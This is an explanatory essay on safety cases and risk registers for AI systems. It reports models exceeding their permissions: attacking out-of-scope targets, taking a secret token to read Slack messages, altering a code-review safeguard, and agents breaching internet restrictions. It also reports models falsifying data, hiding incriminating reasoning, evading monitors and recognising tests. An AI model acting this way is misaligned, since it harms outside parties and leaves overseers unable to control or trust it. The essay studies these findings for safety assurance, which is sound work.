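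Knight's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so only CrowdStrike counts as an example. One example is enough to refute the assumption as DeepMind worded it, but it less clearly refutes a more careful version. Both incidents were accidents, and someone defending the case could say that a scheming model would have to get its harmful change past colleagues watching for sabotage. They would need evidence about who checks which changes and how often they catch a bad one. The reviewers found only a short paragraph on the subject, which they considered an intuitive analogy.

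The analogy between an AI and an employee has other weaknesses. An AI system can work faster than a person and produce more than anyone can read. Many copies of it may make the same mistake at once. The people overseeing it may come to trust it too much, or stop paying attention after too many false alarms.

DeepMind described its evidence that severe harm requires situational awareness as expert consensus, and cited two sources for this part of the premise. According to the reviewers, the cited literature shows at most that awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, which does not establish that "basic" awareness is the minimum for severe harm.

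A case about a single model's abilities also does not address some of the team's own pathways to harm, in which one model affects what a later one can do. A current model might weaken the company's safeguards, or staff might come to rely on it so heavily that the safeguards decay without any scheming. A later model could then cause harm that would have been impossible before.

### How far the proxy tasks support the conclusion

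For each set of tests, the reviewers asked whether the tasks were a reasonable stand-in for the ability, whether the model clearly did badly on them, and whether doing badly meant the model would lack the ability in actual use. They graded the support in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective and the tests overlapped too much to combine.

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
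|---|---|
| It does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks top human-level stealth in deployment | Weak |
| It does not reliably show the aware behaviour that the tasks measure | Moderate |
| It lacks basic situational awareness in deployment | Weak |

The safety case needs the second or the fourth claim, while the tests mainly support the first and third. The reviewers noted that the awareness tasks were narrow, that the stealth tasks were less independent of one another than their number suggests, and that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging. Staff might also give the model tools or a long working history that it didn't have in the tests.

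Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on these exercises under these conditions, which makes dangerous stealth or awareness somewhat less likely, so the evaluations still weakly support a claim of inability. The reviewers did not run the model or find a task on which it schemed successfully, and their review does not show that it could have caused severe harm.

The reviewers go further and argue that testing a model's behaviour without knowing how it works inside can never be enough for a high-stakes decision. They point out that aviation, nuclear power and medical devices all require evidence about how an organisation designs and runs a product, as well as product tests. The calculations for rare failures partly support this argument, since no feasible number of clean trials could establish a failure rate of one in a billion. Whether the safety case needed such a low rate depends on how much harm an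 internally used model could do, which DeepMind had not specified.

The seriousness of the reviewers' criticisms also depends on what the safety case was for. They held it to the standard for a case that supports a deployment decision. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the DeepMind paper, but the reviewers couldn't determine whether the company had used the case to make its decision or had meant it as research. A research paper can reasonably omit a list of hazards or a model of the company's systems, but its conclusion still can't be stronger than its tests support.

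DeepMind had only a small part in the review. Phuong clarified the intended top claim before the work began, and the company could comment on a draft near the end. The review's main text does not report any comments from DeepMind on the findings.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

An older criticism of safety cases comes from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She argues that a team asked to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She recommends that the team try to show that the system is unsafe instead. In our example, the red team found a request that made the coding agent delete projects, and the developer could easily dismiss that request as unrealistic.

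The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. Its safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, reported in 2009 that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident. Those who prepared the Nimrod's had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for over thirty years, and had treated the work as paperwork. The contractor handed over its part with most of the hazards it had listed still open or unclassified.

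Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases". He wanted the organisation that runs the system to write them, in a short form that its staff would use. Barrett and colleagues likewise recommend that the developer write its own case and take responsibility for it, in a workplace where people can criticise the case without fear of blame.

One reply to Leveson is to make the search for defeaters part of writing the case. This helps, but its writers still decide which doubts are serious, and they can list doubts and set them aside without estimating the risk, as DeepMind did in its paper. Independent review is a stronger safeguard. Barrett's team followed Leveson's advice by trying to show that the system was not safe to deploy, and METR has reviewed risk reports by Anthropic. But reviewers who set out to find faults will nearly always find some, so the release manager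 still needs an estimate of how much each defeater would change the conclusion.

Review also takes time. DeepMind meant its case to cover immediate successors to the tested model for four months. A three-month review that started on the day of publication would have left one month to use the findings. But the review came out in April 2026, almost a year after DeepMind's paper. The reviewers think working closely with the developer would help, because they could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing description of the system instead of reconstructing it themselves.

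Feakins and colleagues at the University of York want frontier AI safety cases to return to established safety-assurance practice. DeepMind's publication lacked several documents that are ordinary in that practice, including numerical risk-reduction targets, a table linking each safety requirement to a test, and a summary of the risk left after safeguards. Following established practice would have made these omissions obvious, but it doesn't guarantee a good argument. The Nimrod's safety case was flawed even though it came from an industry with decades of experience.

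### Whether the person who signs understands the case

The Nimrod case failed partly because people treated it as a document to deliver. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that this attitude will become more common as developers hurry to release systems and use AI to write their safety documents. A case could then be coherent and well presented without anyone at the company understanding it.

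The paper, from August 2026, reuses DeepMind's scheming argument in a new setting. A fictional company, RobotCorp, makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI coding agent to write some of their software. The manager who approves this would complete a personal statement that she understands the decision, the system and the safety argument well enough to decide. She would support it by showing that she can explain, reason with, challenge and revise the argument, and predict what follows from a change. She would also list what she doesn't understand and say whether it matters.

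In the earlier coding agent example, an examiner might ask the release manager whether the top claim still holds if one task in ten contains a hidden instruction. If she can't work out that the claim fails, her signature on the safety case provides little assurance.

The RobotCorp team dropped the premise about human oversight that it had taken from DeepMind's case and developed a separate argument about checking code. It also had to consider what happens if someone discovers scheming late. RobotCorp could switch off the coding agent, but the agent's code would already be running in customers' robots.

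The authors report that the method was workable and that trying to justify their understanding led them to change the system as well as the argument. However, this was a role-playing exercise by the people who had developed the method, and they did not try their tests of understanding on a real decision-maker. They also noticed that companies like RobotCorp, which build a safety case around somebody else's model, need a safety case for the model itself, and AI developers do not currently supply one.

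### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

DeepMind's case was about using a finished model. OpenAI has proposed that developers write safety cases earlier, during training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), it argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing well. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this "an aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

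OpenAI had recent reasons to worry about harm before release. In July its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. A pre-deployment evaluation would come too late to prevent incidents like these. But OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how staff or customers later use a model, as The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

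The technical part of the proposal has three layers. Developers should first remove training tasks that reward cheating, and watch for models that recognise when they are being tested. They should then isolate the model from outside systems and keep attacking their own isolation measures to find gaps. Finally, they should monitor the model's actions as it trains. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically.

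The rules for approving a run deal more directly with confirmation bias. Bu Shuqing describes them in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. After the training team writes its safety case, another team member looks for holes in the argument and assesses the risk separately in a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a research head, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument. If a new finding might invalidate the case, OpenAI should immediately activate a plan to pause all affected runs.

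The dissenting report resembles Leveson's advice, since one person has the job of arguing that the run is unsafe. But that person works for the same company and presumably faces some of the same pressure to keep training. Individual vetoes may help more, because one unconvinced leader can stop a run.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the proposal as a large improvement on current practice. He would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that the power to stop a run is not concentrated at one level of management. He doubts that doing everything on the list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

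By November 2026 OpenAI had introduced safety cases, which it had earlier proposed, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company says it requires a safety review before a model moves from sandboxed research to use by employees, and from there to the public. It also signed agreements with four outside organisations whose assessments are meant to complement its safety cases. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz thinks the partners are credible but have less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

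One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions.
- Demanding tests, including attacks by red teams, fail to provoke subversion.
- No model has tried it while OpenAI's own staff were using it.
- The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

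The third claim depends on the fourth. If a model can plan subversion without leaving detectable reasoning, a search of OpenAI's records that finds no attempts is weak evidence that there were none. Apollo would therefore have to settle the fourth claim before OpenAI could rely on that result in its safety case.

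## Whether results hold in deployment

A safety case for the coding agent has to get from "it passed in testing" to "it will be safe in use". The 3,000 clean tasks supported a limit of 100 destructive commands per 100,000 tasks. To apply that limit to customers, the developer has to assume that:

- customers will use the same configured system that the testers used
- customers and their tasks will resemble the ones in the test
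- the testers tried as hard to make the agent cause harm as anyone will after release
- the agent behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test
- nothing important changes when the agent handles millions of tasks instead of thousands

If one of these premises is false, the test result may still be accurate for the situation tested, but the risk in the situation the release manager is deciding about could be higher or lower. Barnett and Thiergart give a simple example. If a system answers 60% of a standard set of security questions, testers can expect it to answer about 60% of further questions from the same set, but real tasks don't come from a standard set.

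### Testing with the safeguards off

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, often tests a different configuration from the one the public will use. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's tests of an OpenAI model before release. The researchers gave the model hard hacking challenges and told it which parts of a network it could attack. Internet access seemed to be on by accident, and notes from earlier attempts listed only failures. They wanted to know whether the model would attack outsiders, for instance through a supply-chain attack (an attack through a supplier), such as slipping malicious code into open-source software that the target used. Other language models simulated the network, the internet and the people on it, so nobody was in danger.

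The researchers switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters that OpenAI built to block activity such as supply-chain attacks. Without them, Astra attempted a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The researchers counted an attempt even if the simulated software maintainer rejected the code. Some runs ended early because the model couldn't get past a simulated CAPTCHA, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

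The result is evidence about inherent risk. Without filters, Astra sometimes attacks uninvolved people to finish a hard task, at least in simulation. Other models have done so outside simulation. AISI disclosed that in a test with live internet access, agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

The 29.2% rate was measured with the filters off, so it doesn't establish how often the released system would do this. Souly and colleagues think OpenAI's safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour, but they didn't measure how much. About 12% of runs would still include the behaviour if the filters stopped 60% of attempts, and 1.5% would if they stopped 95%. Finding out which is closer requires running the same scenarios with the filters on. Until someone does that, the released system's entry for this risk shouldn't be recorded as either 29.2% or zero.

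The 29.2% figure is also not the rate for ordinary work. The researchers used a language model to write the scenarios and told it which situations were likely to bring out the behaviour. Ordinary requests, such as a customer asking for help with a spreadsheet, don't involve those situations.

AISI disables the classifiers to measure a model's underlying capability, as OpenAI explains in its account of another test. This provides one of the two results that Bowen and colleagues want companies to publish. The other comes from testing the system with its safeguards on, and even that result applies only until the system changes.

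Prompts are part of the configuration too. On the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to attack, Souly and colleagues added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Full attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results with and without another safeguard. The company placed its models in simulated workplace applications and counted unauthorised transactions. It then repeated the tests with a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the model should stop and ask for the user's approval.

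| Unauthorised transactions | Without the policy | With the policy | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% | Factor of 5.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% | Factor of 1.6 |

OpenAI deliberately made these tasks difficult, so the rates don't apply to everyday use. But a developer that measured the policy's effect on Sol and assumed it would be the same on Astra would have predicted a rate of 1.3%, when the actual rate was 4.3%. A safeguard that worked well on one model may do much less for the next, partly because the next model already avoids the mistakes the safeguard used to catch.

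### Two tests, opposite rankings

OpenAI ran its own test of whether a model stuck on a hacking challenge would attack something off limits. It took the hardest problems from the ExploitGym benchmark and planted a second copy of each answer in the surrounding test equipment, where a model could steal it with some effort. With production safeguards off, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted copy in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none.

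Astra is much safer than Sol by this test, but in AISI's test it attacked outsiders more than four times as often. Neither test included the safeguards, and a risk register could easily list both results under the same heading, "agent attacks out-of-scope systems".

Nobody has established why the two results differ. The planted answer was inside the test equipment, whereas AISI's targets belonged to strangers on the internet. OpenAI had trained Astra not to cheat or take unauthorised actions, and a model might apply that training to test equipment but not to other people's software. AISI's runs also began with a long record of failed attempts. Whatever the reason, a developer that had run only the first test could have marked a risk as resolved that the second would have given it reason to reopen. OpenAI warns that the zero result is limited evidence about other tasks.

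Whether results hold in deployment depends on who responds to the agent as well as on the tasks. On the ten scenarios where Astra attacked most often, it asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. It received the automated reply "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement", and in 44% of runs it treated that as permission. A customer watching would often have said no, but the automated reply is fairly realistic for agents that customers leave running overnight.

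Many benchmarks make it hard to tell which tasks and users a score applies to. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 166 rely mainly on pass or failure rates. Some present the failure rate as the probability of unsafe behaviour, though it depends on which prompts the designers chose. Halving a model's score for toxic language doesn't necessarily halve the harm to people. When the researchers combined failure rates with estimates of how often each situation arises in real use, systems with similar scores differed in implied risk by about a factor of ten.

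### Novices in a biology laboratory

By 2025 the best language models were beating experts on written tests of laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. A developer might conclude from this that the models would help a beginner do dangerous laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested that conclusion in what they describe as the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

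The study's 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, the participants worked by themselves in a real laboratory on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a list of objectives, but no protocols. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

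The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Success rate that forecasters expected for the core tasks | 27% | 12% |

The ratio of the two completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. After the trial, the researchers pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with language models also got further through the procedures, with more people completing 21 of the 22 intermediate steps.

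The finding of no significant difference does not rule out that language models made success more likely. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, because so few people finished in either group. The forecasters greatly overestimated how many people would succeed, expecting about 21 of the 77 people with language models to finish when only four did. But they also expected language models to make success 2.25 times as likely, and that ratio lies inside both of the trial's intervals. A developer could therefore use these results to lower the success rates in an uplift calculation like the one by Clymer and colleagues, but not to set the uplift to zero.

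The trial shows what written tests leave out. Experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to show than to describe. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

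The trial's results may also not hold in deployment. It ran from June to August 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Much more capable models have been released since. The models had no safety classifiers, so the trial measured help from an unprotected system. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case.

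### How hard do attackers try?

Testers have a limited budget and a deadline, constraints that attackers may not share. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably find more of a model's capabilities than an amateur could, but perhaps not more than a government with specialists and money to spend. If somebody steals the model's weights, testers also lose the advantage of having versions of the model that attackers lack.

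AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's compute changes the measured difficulty of the tasks it can complete. If a developer stops an agent after an hour, the test measures only what the agent can do in that hour.

An attacker can also keep trying. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hid instructions in outside content. If each attack independently had a 0.21% chance of success, 15 attempts would succeed at least once about 3% of the time. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, used 1,810 attacks selected from its own red-teaming contests and estimated that 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time. The two tests used different attacks and settings, so the comparison is rough. The number of attempts matters a lot for the payment assistant because a criminal can plant 15 versions of the same text with little more effort than planting one.

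AISI's hardest test shows how difficult it is to adjust for all these differences at once. In December 2026 the institute reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. Twelve successes in 12 runs support a success rate of at least 78% with 95% confidence, but only under the test's conditions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how those conditions differed from a real attack.

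| Condition in the test | Effect on the attacker, compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| The models' safeguards were off | Easier |
| No security staff were watching the network | Easier |
| A Windows protection for stored credentials was off | Easier |
| A mistake in the set-up gave the models access to internal services from the start | Easier |
| No person was guiding the models | Harder |
| The network had no neglected old systems | Probably harder |

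Most of these differences helped the models, but the test did not necessarily exaggerate the danger to every company. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result was not proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. To find out how much each difference matters, testers have to change it and rerun the test. AISI plans to do this for the starting position by testing models from both outside and inside the network.

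### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often a model mentions a test in the reasoning it writes before acting. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental run.

Rates in 2026 are higher still. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra showed awareness in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning effort setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest setting. These tests used different scenarios from those in 2025, so the rates don't form a clean trend.

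Astra also behaved well in these tests. In one simulated research task, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the prompt explained the harm that false data would cause, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs, which would ordinarily support an upper limit of 15 incidents per 100,000 runs. But Apollo, which had only three days to test the model, said that with so much evaluation awareness, the low rates were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

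A developer could respond by discarding every run in which the model mentioned a test. OpenAI similarly suggests that tests in which a model reasons about how it will be graded can be treated like tests the model saw during training. Suppose the coding agent had shown awareness in 41.1% of its 3,000 clean tasks. Discarding those leaves 1,767 tasks and raises the upper limit on the rate of destructive commands from 100 to 170 per 100,000 tasks. That is still below the criterion of 200, so the risk stays retired. If the agent had shown awareness in 50.6% of the tasks, 1,482 tasks would remain after discarding, the limit would be 202, and the developer would have to reopen the risk.

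This correction is probably too small. The remaining tasks may not be a fair sample, because a model is most likely to suspect a test when the opportunity for harm seems too convenient, and those are the tasks the developer most needs. The model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it, so the stated rate is best read as a minimum.

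Awareness can also make a model behave worse. In AISI's supply-chain test, Astra sometimes justified an attack by saying that its target was simulated. Souly and colleagues think this may explain some of the attacks and part of the difference from older models. But Astra's stated reason may not have been the real cause. It once concluded that a file's fingerprint was fake because it had 63 characters instead of 64, though the fingerprint had 64. It also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real.

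A developer can't assume that a model's awareness of being tested always makes it look safer than it is. The developer can try to make the test more convincing, but results can change a lot when the test changes. The behaviour appeared in 60 of 499 runs (12%) of an earlier, less realistic version of AISI's test, compared with 29.2% of runs in the later version. AISI changed several things between the two versions, so the increase can't be attributed to realism alone.

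### From thousands of tasks to millions

Some risks change with the number of people using a system, even if the system stays the same. The simplest reason is that more tasks bring more incidents. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. Astra is safer per task, but if customers trust it more and give it more than 2.1 times as many tasks, it will cause more serious incidents in total than Sol did. At that scale, failures too rare to appear in any test will also start to happen.

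Safeguards that depend on people may weaken as use grows. The payment assistant's confirmation step let through 2% of rogue payment attempts, leaving an expected loss of £100,000 a year. Suppose customers who once saw a confirmation request every month now see ten a day and start approving them without reading them. If 20% of rogue attempts then get through, the expected loss rises to £1 million a year. A test with fresh volunteers who each see a handful of requests would not reveal this.

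Attackers also target popular systems more often. A new assistant with 500 users may encounter no malicious web pages because nobody has written any to attack it.

Agents may also affect one another, which testing one agent at a time can't show. OpenAI began measuring this after its agents coordinated in the Hugging Face attack. On similar problems, Sol speculated about the presence of other agents in 43% of the runs that OpenAI sampled. Astra did so in under 4%, and arguably tried to contact another agent in 0.2%. At that rate, a developer running 100,000 agents should expect about 200 such attempts. OpenAI says that none of its measurements cover agents working for the same user in the same coding tool, though it had seen such agents communicate in internal testing.

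### Building tests from real usage

The most direct way to make test tasks realistic is to use real ones. For the simulation of 54,218 tasks, OpenAI applied a method like that of Williams and colleagues to past work its employees had done with Codex, its coding agent. Astra and Sol each wrote a new final turn, and another model simulated the responses of the files and tools they used.

This revealed failures that a test designer might not have thought of. When an employee asked for help with duplicate notifications, Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. In another case, it altered a safeguard that blocked unreviewed code from going live.

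The tasks also seem to have been more convincing than purpose-built ones. Astra showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, well below the rates Apollo found. When OpenAI asked another model to pick the real ending from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Still, models showed awareness in only 0.76% of the original conversations. Those conversations came from a mixture of models, so part of the gap may be due to Astra itself.

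AISI has had some success with realism too. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test environment that imitates the inside of an AI company. None of the models tested could reliably distinguish records from this environment from those of real deployment. That was in April. By September, Astra was correctly pointing out errors in a different AISI simulation, so a test environment may need frequent improvement to stay convincing.

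Replaying old tasks has limits that better simulation won't remove. The new model writes only the final turn, so the developer can't see where it would have taken the conversation earlier. Old tasks don't include work that customers will attempt only because the new model is better. OpenAI notes that its employees' tasks differ from those of outside customers, so it treats the results mainly as evidence about internal use. If the coding agent were its developer's first product, the developer would have no past tasks to replay.

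How a developer selects real tasks also matters. OpenAI's "Production Benchmarks" contain conversations representative of difficult cases from real use, and the company warns that the benchmarks' error rates don't represent average traffic. A developer needs difficult cases to find failures and a random sample to estimate how often they happen.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can also release a system to a few users first and watch what happens. OpenAI did this internally with Astra. The model had to pass alignment tests before internal use, and then went through a period of restricted deployment before employees could use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI says this experience shaped the monitoring it later applied to customers. This is the company's own account, and it includes no comparison with a model released all at once, so it is weak evidence that staging reduces harm.

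The payment assistant completed 300 test tasks without a failure, but its expected loss could still be as high as £2 million a year, above the tolerance of £500,000. Suppose the developer first releases it to a small group of customers who will run 3,000 tasks in total. Even at a failure rate of 1%, the highest rate consistent with the test results, those tasks would produce about 30 rogue attempts. With the confirmation step in place, the expected loss would be £600.

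If the true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, the group will see 1.5 attempts on average. There is an 81% chance that it will see two or fewer, in which case the upper limit on the failure rate falls to 0.21% or lower. That corresponds to at most £420,000 a year, which is within the tolerance. The developer has therefore risked very little money to get ten times as much evidence as the test provided, all of it from real tasks.

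The calculation depends on the early customers resembling later ones, and they may not. People who volunteer for a trial are often more skilled and careful than average, and attackers may wait until there are more customers. A developer can reduce the first problem by choosing customers at random, but can do little about the second. The 3,000 tasks also don't show what happens when customers grow tired of confirmation requests.

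Staged deployment suits harms that are small and quickly noticed. It is a poor fit when a single failure could be catastrophic, because that failure could happen even with ten users. Starting with restricted use inside the company is also safe only if the system can't do serious harm there.

### Comparing forecasts with what happens

A developer that writes down its expected incident rate before release can check it afterwards. Few developers have published the results of such checks. Williams and colleagues did, and most of their forecasts were within a factor of five of the real rate. The Astra simulation compared only the simulated behaviour of two models, so it didn't check either forecast against real use.

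A developer could base a safety margin on the errors that Williams and colleagues found. If real rates can be five times the forecast, the coding agent, whose test limit is 100 destructive commands per 100,000 tasks, could run 500 in deployment, above the criterion of 200. To leave room for a fivefold error, the developer would need a test limit of 40, which takes about 7,500 tasks without a destructive command instead of 3,000. The factor of five comes mainly from conversations with a chatbot, so it's only a rough guide for a coding agent.

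When a forecast is wrong, the developer can use the failure to find the false premise. Suppose customers run 20,000 tasks and report 60 destructive commands, when the limit allowed for about 20. The developer can rerun the affected tasks in the test environment. If the agent deletes files there too, the original test tasks were unlike the customers' tasks. If it behaves well, the cause may be a difference in configuration, or the agent may have recognised the test. The developer can then change the test settings to match the customers' one at a time until the failure reappears.

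This works only for incidents that someone notices. A customer will usually notice a missing project, but not a password that the agent has copied into a log file. Automated monitors can catch some of these, but OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to. An observed rate below the forecast may mean the agent is safer than the developer expected, or that the monitor is missing incidents. To find out which, the developer can plant known incidents in the traffic and count how many the monitor catches. If it catches 30 out of 100, the true rate is probably about three times the observed one, provided the planted incidents are no easier to spot than real ones.

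## When evidence expires and a retired risk reopens

Incident reports can show that a test result never applied to customers' work. A result can also apply at release and stop applying later. The coding agent's 3,000 clean tasks retired the risk of destructive commands only for the version and setting the developer tested, so the entry should include both.

Several kinds of change can reopen it:

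- Further training may alter behaviour that nobody meant to alter. Williams and colleagues found that many rates of misbehaviour shifted from one OpenAI model to the next.
- New tools or permissions give the agent new things to damage.
- A new safeguard can cause harm of its own. A filter that strips anything resembling a password from the agent's output might also strip settings from a customer's configuration file, which destroys data.
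- A new group of users may work differently. Beginners may keep no backups and approve commands that a professional would question.
- Somebody may discover a new method of misuse, such as a wording for hidden instructions that the agent nearly always obeys.

The last of these can happen even if the developer changes nothing. A developer that reviews its register only when it updates the product would miss it, so evidence needs an expiry date as well as a list of the changes that would invalidate it.

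### R-BED's Evidence Validity Register

Srivastava proposes a second register that lists evidence instead of risks. Each item records the claim it supports, the test and logs behind it, its owner, and the exact system configuration the developer tested, including monitoring. Every item has a review deadline, and some also have an expiry date, after which they can't support any claim.

Engineers also declare which components each item depends on, and whether each dependence is critical, relevant or peripheral. When a component changes, they look up the effect:

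| Dependence on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means the developer can't use the evidence for new decisions until somebody reruns the test, though the evidence can support the existing release up to a stated deadline. Evidence marked "invalid" no longer supports its claim, which becomes unresolved. An item with no declared dependencies needs a retest after any change larger than a patch, so engineers can't avoid a retest by leaving the dependencies field blank.

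Approval to release a system can't outlast the earliest hard expiry date among the evidence it depends on. If the test of hidden instructions expires after 90 days because attackers' methods change quickly, the approval expires then too, even if the other tests are valid for a year.

### The coding agent gains access to production servers

Suppose the developer has retired all four risks in the coding agent's register. Customers now want the agent to work on their production servers, the live machines that run their websites and services. The model stays the same, but its permissions change, and the developer classes the change as major. With invented dependencies, the effects would be:

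| Evidence | Dependence on permissions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 clean-up tasks in copied projects | Critical | Invalid |
| Tasks with planted passwords | Relevant | Retest |
| Tasks with hidden instructions | Relevant | Retest |
| Security review of the agent's code | Peripheral | Review |
| Test of the security scanner on known flaws | None | No effect |

The risk of destructive commands reopens. The copied projects contained no live databases, so the clean-up tasks provide no evidence of what the agent would do to one. The results of the tests with passwords and hidden instructions have also expired for this decision, because R-BED does not allow evidence awaiting a retest to support expanding the system's authority.

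The evidence from the security review is probably still valid, since the agent should write much the same code whether or not it can reach a server. But the developer set its limit of 200 flaws per 100,000 tasks when customers' own reviewers could check the code before it went live. If the agent can now install its code itself, the same rate of flaws could do far more harm, so the limit may be too lax. The dependency table won't show this because it covers evidence, not limits.

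Customers who leave server access off still use the configuration the developer tested. The developer should therefore split each affected entry in two, one for agents with server access and one for agents without it.

The register can show that a decision is needed, but Srivastava leaves it to the person with authority over the release. Deleting a live database may be irreversible, which makes it a high-consequence harm in R-BED. The approver must then be someone outside the evaluation team who is not the product's business owner, so a release manager who is also responsible for the agent's sales could not fill that role.

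The approver can't allow full access while the claim about destructive commands is unresolved. Limiting access to 5% of customers wouldn't satisfy R-BED either, because the agent could delete fewer databases but could still delete one. Read-only access might be acceptable if the servers themselves enforce it and someone has tested the block. If testers force 3,000 attempts to alter a server and all of them fail, the upper limit on the success rate of such attempts is 0.1%. To let the agent make changes later, the developer would need to run new clean-up tasks on copies of servers.

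### How much depends on the labels

If the engineers had labeled the server access a minor change, the clean-up tasks would have needed only a retest, and the tests with hidden instructions would have needed only a review. A team that wants to release has a reason to prefer the milder label.

The size of a change is also a poor guide to its effect on a language model. In AISI's supply-chain test, one extra sentence in the instructions prevented most of Astra's attacks. An engineer who deleted that sentence might call it a patch, and under Srivastava's table a patch doesn't affect evidence unless the dependence is critical. His rules also don't cover small changes that add up, and he says organisations should set their own limit for these.

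Srivastava illustrates the register with the invented refund agent. After a major change to the model, one of the agent's four items of evidence is invalid, one needs retesting, one needs review, and one is unaffected. But he chose the dependencies to reproduce a table from his own earlier specification, so the example can't show that real dependencies are this limited. Most AI evaluations depend critically on the model, so retraining it would still invalidate most of the evidence. The register would save more work when a developer changes something around the model, such as a single safeguard. Srivastava has released only a demonstration script for the register, and he says the burden of keeping such records at scale is unknown.

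### Safety cases that change with their evidence

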